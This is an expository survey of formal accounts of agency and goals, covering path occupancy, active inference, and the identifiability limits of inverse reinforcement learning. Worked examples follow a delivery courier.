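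Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that each of the three ways of scoring arrival described earlier (persistent goals, exact timing and opportunity windows) has a matching measure of skill diversity. The proof links each measure to how strongly the agent's future depends on the goal it is given. No single measure is best for all three, so they advise choosing the training objective to suit the later task. Their main results also assume that every state is equally likely to be the goal. Control is therefore good preparation for unknown goals only under certain assumptions about which goals the agent will face and how reaching them will be scored.

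### Filling the space of paths

Maximum path occupancy rewards variety in the agent's future actions and states. The agent maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [−α ln π(aₜ|sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)]

The logarithms are large and negative for improbable events, so the agent scores highly when its actions and their results are hard to predict. The constants α and β weight the actions and the results, respectively. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that always has two actions to choose from can score ln 2/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.9, and one that always has four can score 13.9. In a dead end, where only one action is possible, the score is 0 from then on, so the agent avoids dead ends even though nobody has told it to survive.

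Proponents see this as a reason to treat food and safety as means rather than ends. An animal that starves has no more paths to follow, so maximizing the objective leads it to eat without a separate reward for eating. But the formula is still an expected discounted sum, and it ranks policies as a reward does. Choices made in setting it up also affect behaviour. If β is positive, an agent may seek out a place where random events keep moving it around, even if it has no control over them. If a designer splits "drive" into "drive with the radio on" and "drive with the radio off", driving becomes more attractive.

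### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, describes an agent that minimises a quantity called expected free energy. For a single future step, one common form is

G(π) = Σ q(s|π) ln[q(s|π)/p*(s)] + E[H(o|s)]

In this formula, q(s|π) is the probability of ending up in state s under the policy, and p*(s) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to s as a preferred state. The first term, risk, measures how far the expected outcome departs from the preferred distribution. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about observations given the state. This term makes the agent prefer places where it can tell what state it is in.

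Suppose the courier can always see where he is, so that ambiguity is zero, and the only outcome considered is whether he has reached the customer by step 10. If p* gives arrival a probability of 0.99, the long road has a risk of 0.010 and the short track 0.041, so the road is best. If that probability is 0.9, the road's risk is 0.105 and the track's is 0.017, so the track is best, because its 95% chance of arrival is closer to the preferred 90% than the road's certain arrival is. If p* gives the river a high probability, the agent drives into it. If p* is uniform, the agent spreads itself over the states as evenly as it can.

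Active inference therefore has no separate reward, but p* serves the same purpose. Proponents of active inference argue that p* need not be arbitrary, because it can describe the states that a particular kind of organism must occupy to stay alive, such as a body temperature near 37°C for a human. An animal's p* would then come from its biology rather than a designer's wishes, whereas someone has to specify p* for a delivery van.

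## Can the goal be inferred from behaviour instead of being specified first?

If nobody has stated an agent's goal, we can try to infer it from the agent's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy, or from recorded runs, and looks for a reward that the policy maximises. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions several uses, including studying animals and learning a reward from demonstrations when it is too hard to write one by hand.

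How accurately the goal must be inferred depends on its use. A program that only has to imitate a driver can use any reward that produces the same driving. To predict what the driver will do after a road closes, the program needs the reward he actually pursues, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

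If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal. A designer such as Alice could also single out any deterministic policy as optimal, even one that has a courier drive into the river and sit there, by giving +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Following the policy then earns 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible return, and a single departure at step t lowers the return by 2γᵗ.

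"Optimal for some reward" is therefore true of every policy and says nothing about any of them until we restrict the rewards. One common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, so an agent earns nothing merely for choosing a particular action. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell for this case. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

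(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the rewards of the states. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the policy's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those that a leads to. Each inequality excludes some rewards, but R = 0 satisfies them all.

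Other rewards also remain possible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, observe that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Suppose that A, B and C are villages, and a courier drives from A to B and stays there. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for the three villages explain this, and so do −1, 0 and 0. We could learn more by putting him in C. If he stays there, he doesn't especially like B. If he drives to B, both explanations remain possible, because someone who only dislikes A is indifferent between B and C and might still drive to B.

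### Bonuses that cancel out

If runs never end, adding the same constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment. Amin and Singh treat rewards that differ only in these ways as different representations of the same incentives.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. We choose a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies of every Markov decision process. Over a run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additional rewards sum to

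[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The first term goes to zero as n grows, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The values of all policies from a given state change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

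Suppose the courier's γ is 0.99, the ford has a potential of 0.5 and every other place has a potential of 0. Reaching the ford earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Leaving it one step later subtracts 0.5 from his reward, or 0.495 after discounting. If he stays, he loses 0.005 at every step, which adds up to the same amount after discounting. The bonus is cancelled either way, so nobody can tell from his behaviour whether his reward includes it.

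A designer can use such bonuses to guide a learning agent without changing its goal. The marathon runner who rewarded herself for every improvement went wrong because she left out the matching penalty for getting slower. If the agent's run can end, its final state needs a potential of 0, since otherwise the agent could keep a bonus that no later penalty cancels. If there is no discounting and runs end in different states, a change in potential can be the whole goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a utility of this form for preferences that depend only on where a run starts and ends.

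### What one environment reveals

If an optimal courier always takes the long road instead of the track, his choices show only that the road is at least as good. If he sometimes errs, and his errors follow a known rule, their frequency also shows how much he prefers the road. Suppose he chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is his expected return after the action and λ is a known level of randomness. If λ is 0.5 and he takes the road 88% of the time, the road's Q is higher than the track's by 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.

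It doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from the immediate reward and how much from later ones. Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of their choices. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and for any function v of the state, they prove that exactly one reward produces both the policy π and the values v:

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

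The last two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −v. A process with 20 states and four actions has 80 rewards. The policy has only 60 independent probabilities, because the four in each state add up to 1, so the rewards keep 20 degrees of freedom.

Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about an agent's reward function, assuming that the observer has unlimited data and knows the environment, the discount factor and the rule behind any errors the agent makes.

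| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices with errors of the kind above | Potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that preserve the average |
| A person's comparisons of parts of runs, with known random errors | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
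| The same comparisons without errors | At least the unit of reward, and in some processes more |

Reward can be shifted drastically between next states without changing its average. At the ford, the courier reaches the customer with probability 0.95 and the river with probability 0.05. A reward of 1 for the customer and 0 for the river averages 0.95, and so does a reward of 0 for the customer and 19 for the river. An observer cannot tell from the courier's choices which of the two rewards applies.

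This is harmless if we only want a good policy for the same river, because both rewards make the same actions optimal. But suppose heavy rain reduces the chance of crossing to one half. An attempt is now worth 0.5 under the first reward and 9.5 under the second, so an agent trained on the second tries to cross the flooded ford. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any average reward. The result requires that rewards may depend on the next state.

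### What several environments reveal

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's state rewards, up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. This doesn't hold for an agent that has the same reward in every state, since it may behave like an agent with any other reward.

A simple case suggests why a few experiments can be enough. Suppose we know that the courier likes B best and A least, and we set their rewards to 1 and 0. He chooses between staying in C for good and a gamble that sends him for good to B with probability p and to A otherwise. The reward of C is at most p if he takes the gamble and at least p if he declines. If we set p to the middle of the remaining range each time, we can find the reward of C to within 0.01 after seven choices. This is von Neumann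 and Morgenstern's way of constructing utilities, with actions in place of stated preferences.

Observing agents with different discount factors can also help, because a bonus that cancels for one γ does not cancel for another. For the courier with γ = 0.99, the bonus of 0.495 at the ford exactly offsets the later penalty. A courier with γ = 0.9 values that penalty at only 0.45, so he gains 0.045 by passing through the ford. If both have the same reward and both err in the way described above, the bonus changes only the second courier's choices.

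Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. To see how this works, suppose two rewards both fit the behaviour of both couriers. The difference between the rewards must then be a shaping term for each discount factor:

v(s) − γ₁ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) = w(s) − γ₂ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′)

for some functions v and w and every action. Rearranging shows that γ₁v − γ₂w has the same average at the next state whichever action the courier takes. If there is a place from which he can drive straight to any other or stay put, γ₁v − γ₂w must be the same everywhere. It follows that v − w is constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, so are v and w. The two rewards therefore differ only by a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies when two or three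 experts with different environments or discount factors are enough.

The observer needs to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) treats them as unknown and tries values in steps of 0.01. In the environments it tests, no reward fits all the experts unless the discount factors are the true ones. But with just two experts in a toy environment, every pair of discount factors yields a reward that fits, and about 40% of these rewards generalise poorly to new tasks.

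### When the agent makes mistakes

The results so far assume that the agent is optimal or errs in a known way. Suppose a courier takes a short track that strands one van in 20, and an observer assumes he knows the risk. She concludes that he treats a stranded run as equivalent to fewer than 162 steps, because otherwise he would do better by taking the road. If he actually believes that the track strands only one van in 1,000, his choice is consistent with any figure up to about 8,000. Seeing him make the same choice on another thousand trips would not reveal her mistake.

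Skalse and Abate note that standard methods assume people act optimally or make random errors, but behavioural research suggests that people discount the future differently than these methods assume and often care about risk. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved. They also prove theorems about how far a policy can depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

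Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer knows nothing about the agent's errors. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A perfectly rational planner turns it into an optimal policy, and a biased planner makes systematic mistakes. With the right planner, any reward fits any behaviour. The courier who drives into the river might be any of these:

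- someone who wants to deliver the parcel and misjudges the ford
- someone who wants nothing and would act this way whatever his reward
- someone who wants to do exactly what he does, and does it
- someone who wants the opposite of what he does and always picks the worst action

All four explanations can match his complete policy, so observing him in more situations may not help. An assistant who wants to serve him but can't rule out any reward risks serving him badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

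Preferring the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the shortest program, doesn't solve the problem. A program for the true planner and reward can generate the whole policy, and a few more lines turn it into a program for the third explanation, which rewards agreement with that policy. The third explanation is therefore never much more complex than the true one. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward also takes only a few lines, and describes a person who wants the exact opposite and systematically fails to get it.

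Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. The problem of reversed signs is more secure because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

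Yet people routinely infer each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone cannot supply. They call these assumptions normative because they encode beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, if we see a courier curse when his van gets stuck, we might infer that he did not want it to get stuck, but only by assuming that cursing is a sign of failure.

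### Which explanations by goals are informative?

A goal can still be useful for predicting behaviour, even if others would predict it equally well. Suppose a courier chooses between two roads at each junction. The hypothesis that he wants to reach the customer quickly gives the quicker road a probability of 0.88, and he takes it 88% of the time. Compared with guessing at 50–50, the hypothesis gains on average

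0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12/0.5) ≈ 0.47 bits per choice

We can use this gain as a measure of how goal-directed his behaviour is. The zero reward gains nothing, because it doesn't favour either road. A reward for doing whatever he does can gain a full bit per choice on the junctions already observed, but it doesn't predict his choice at a new one. The test is therefore informative only if we check the hypothesis on new junctions or fix the permitted rewards in advance. Even then, we can't use it to distinguish a courier who wants to arrive early from one who wants to arrive late but reliably picks the faster road by mistake.

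We can also compare a goal with a mechanical description as explanations of behaviour. If a courier drives through 100 junctions with four roads each, listing his choices takes 200 bits. A program that finds the quickest route to a given address might take 80 bits. If each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the route finder is 2¹²⁰ times as probable as the list before we observe the courier. But if he turns left at every junction, "turn left" is shorter than the route finder, and adding a goal explains nothing more.

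McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a challenge for any test of whether a system is an agent, and cite a Bayesian approach to such testing by Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg. The paper's own framework formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that describing a system by beliefs and desires is a stance an observer can choose to take. The observer attributes to the system a goal and an environment that it supposedly believes it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives the best chance of achieving the goal at least once in that environment.

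McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some attribution. In that attribution, the system believes that any departure from its policy would end all hope of success, much like the dogmatic prior that kept AIXI to a fixed policy. With unlimited memory, a stochastic policy is never the only optimal one, because some deterministic policy does equally well. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution is often useful, but their framework has no way to rank it below a more natural one. They suspect that bounded rationality could solve this problem by requiring a policy only to be the best of those that a limited system can follow. This changes which policies count as optimal. For example, a stochastic policy can be the only optimal one when memory is limited.

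Restricting how a reward may change over time can also narrow the choice of rewards. Shehab and colleagues look for the explanation in which an agent's reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of a run and introduces a new reward only when the current one can no longer explain the agent's choices. They prove that this gives the fewest changes. For a courier who heads for the depot every morning and home every evening, the result might be a single change at midday. This is easier to interpret than a different reward for every minute, but the method assumes that his wishes rarely change.

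### Beliefs and rewards as separate parts

An argument from control theory is meant to derive beliefs and desires instead of assuming them. Suppose an agent receives only partial observations, and we want the policy that earns the most reward. The problem is defined only in terms of observations, actions and rewards, but an optimal policy can always consist of two parts, one that turns the history into a belief state and another that chooses an action from that belief.

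The courier with the river gauge illustrates the division. The first part estimates from a reading how likely the river is to be low, and that calculation is the same whether he wants to deliver the parcel or lose the van in the river. Only the second part, which chooses a route based on that estimate, depends on his goal. If delivery earns the reward, he takes the track only after a "low" reading. If he wanted to lose the van, he would take the track after either reading, since the road never strands him. A new goal therefore requires changing only the second part, while a more accurate gauge requires changing only the first, unless it produces beliefs for which the second part has no action yet.

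The separation is even simpler in a standard control engineering problem, where the system is linear, the random disturbances are normally distributed and the cost is quadratic. The controller estimates the system's state and then acts as if the estimate were exact. In general, though, an agent needs the whole probability distribution over states. For example, the river is more likely to be low after either reading, so a courier who acted only on his best guess would take the track every time.

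This gives a reason to distinguish beliefs from desires, but it doesn't explain where desires come from, because the reward was given as part of the problem. The result also shows only that an optimal agent *can* have these two parts. A table that lists an action for every history can produce the same behaviour without them. The world-model theorem has a similar limit, since a policy can contain information without holding it in a separate model. With limited memory or computing power, the best agent may also track only what matters for its goal, so its beliefs would depend on that goal.

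The separation also doesn't allow an observer to read beliefs from behaviour. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, an agent wants to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it already has. Its first step has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and leading to place X. Otherwise it fails and arrives at Y. A second success would require action A in X, while a first success in Y requires action B. The agent should choose B, because its choice matters only if it is in Y. It therefore behaves as if it were certain of being in Y, although the probability is only 0.1. Ordinary Bayesian beliefs explain the same choice if we redescribe the task so that only the first success counts, and the behaviour doesn't determine which description is right.

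### Does an agent have a goal of its own?

If several attributions fit equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on an observer's reference frame. They start from four conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

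We can draw a person's boundary to include or exclude the stick he is holding. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables we include in a causal model. A rule whose output changes with its input can count as adaptive, or as fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be described as having that setting as its goal, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. To reject these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards or useful explanations.

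Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that we have to choose one, and some choices can be better than others. If we take a working thermostat's goal to be keeping a room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when somebody opens a window, whereas we can't predict anything from the goal of being a thermostat. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames.

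On a contrary view, organisms have goals whether or not anyone describes them. One version appeals to self-maintenance. A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart, so some states are bad *for the bacterium*, whereas no temperature is bad for a thermostat. Another appeals to natural selection. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which gives the heart a function it can fail to perform. If either version is right, biology can rule out many of the rewards that fit an animal's behaviour, including a reward that is zero everywhere.

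These facts are consistent with more than one reward, however. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining human biases as good uses of limited computation in ancestral environments, but object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they firmly deny. Someone who uses contraception is not failing at his own goal, even if he has fewer descendants. Treating self-maintenance as the goal has a similar difficulty, since people sometimes risk their lives for things they value more.

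Whether a policy is good also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its hive usually dies, so stinging is a bad policy for the bee's own survival, but it can be a good one for the colony. Biology can explain why bees sting, but we still have to choose whether to treat the bee or the colony as the agent before we can judge the policy.
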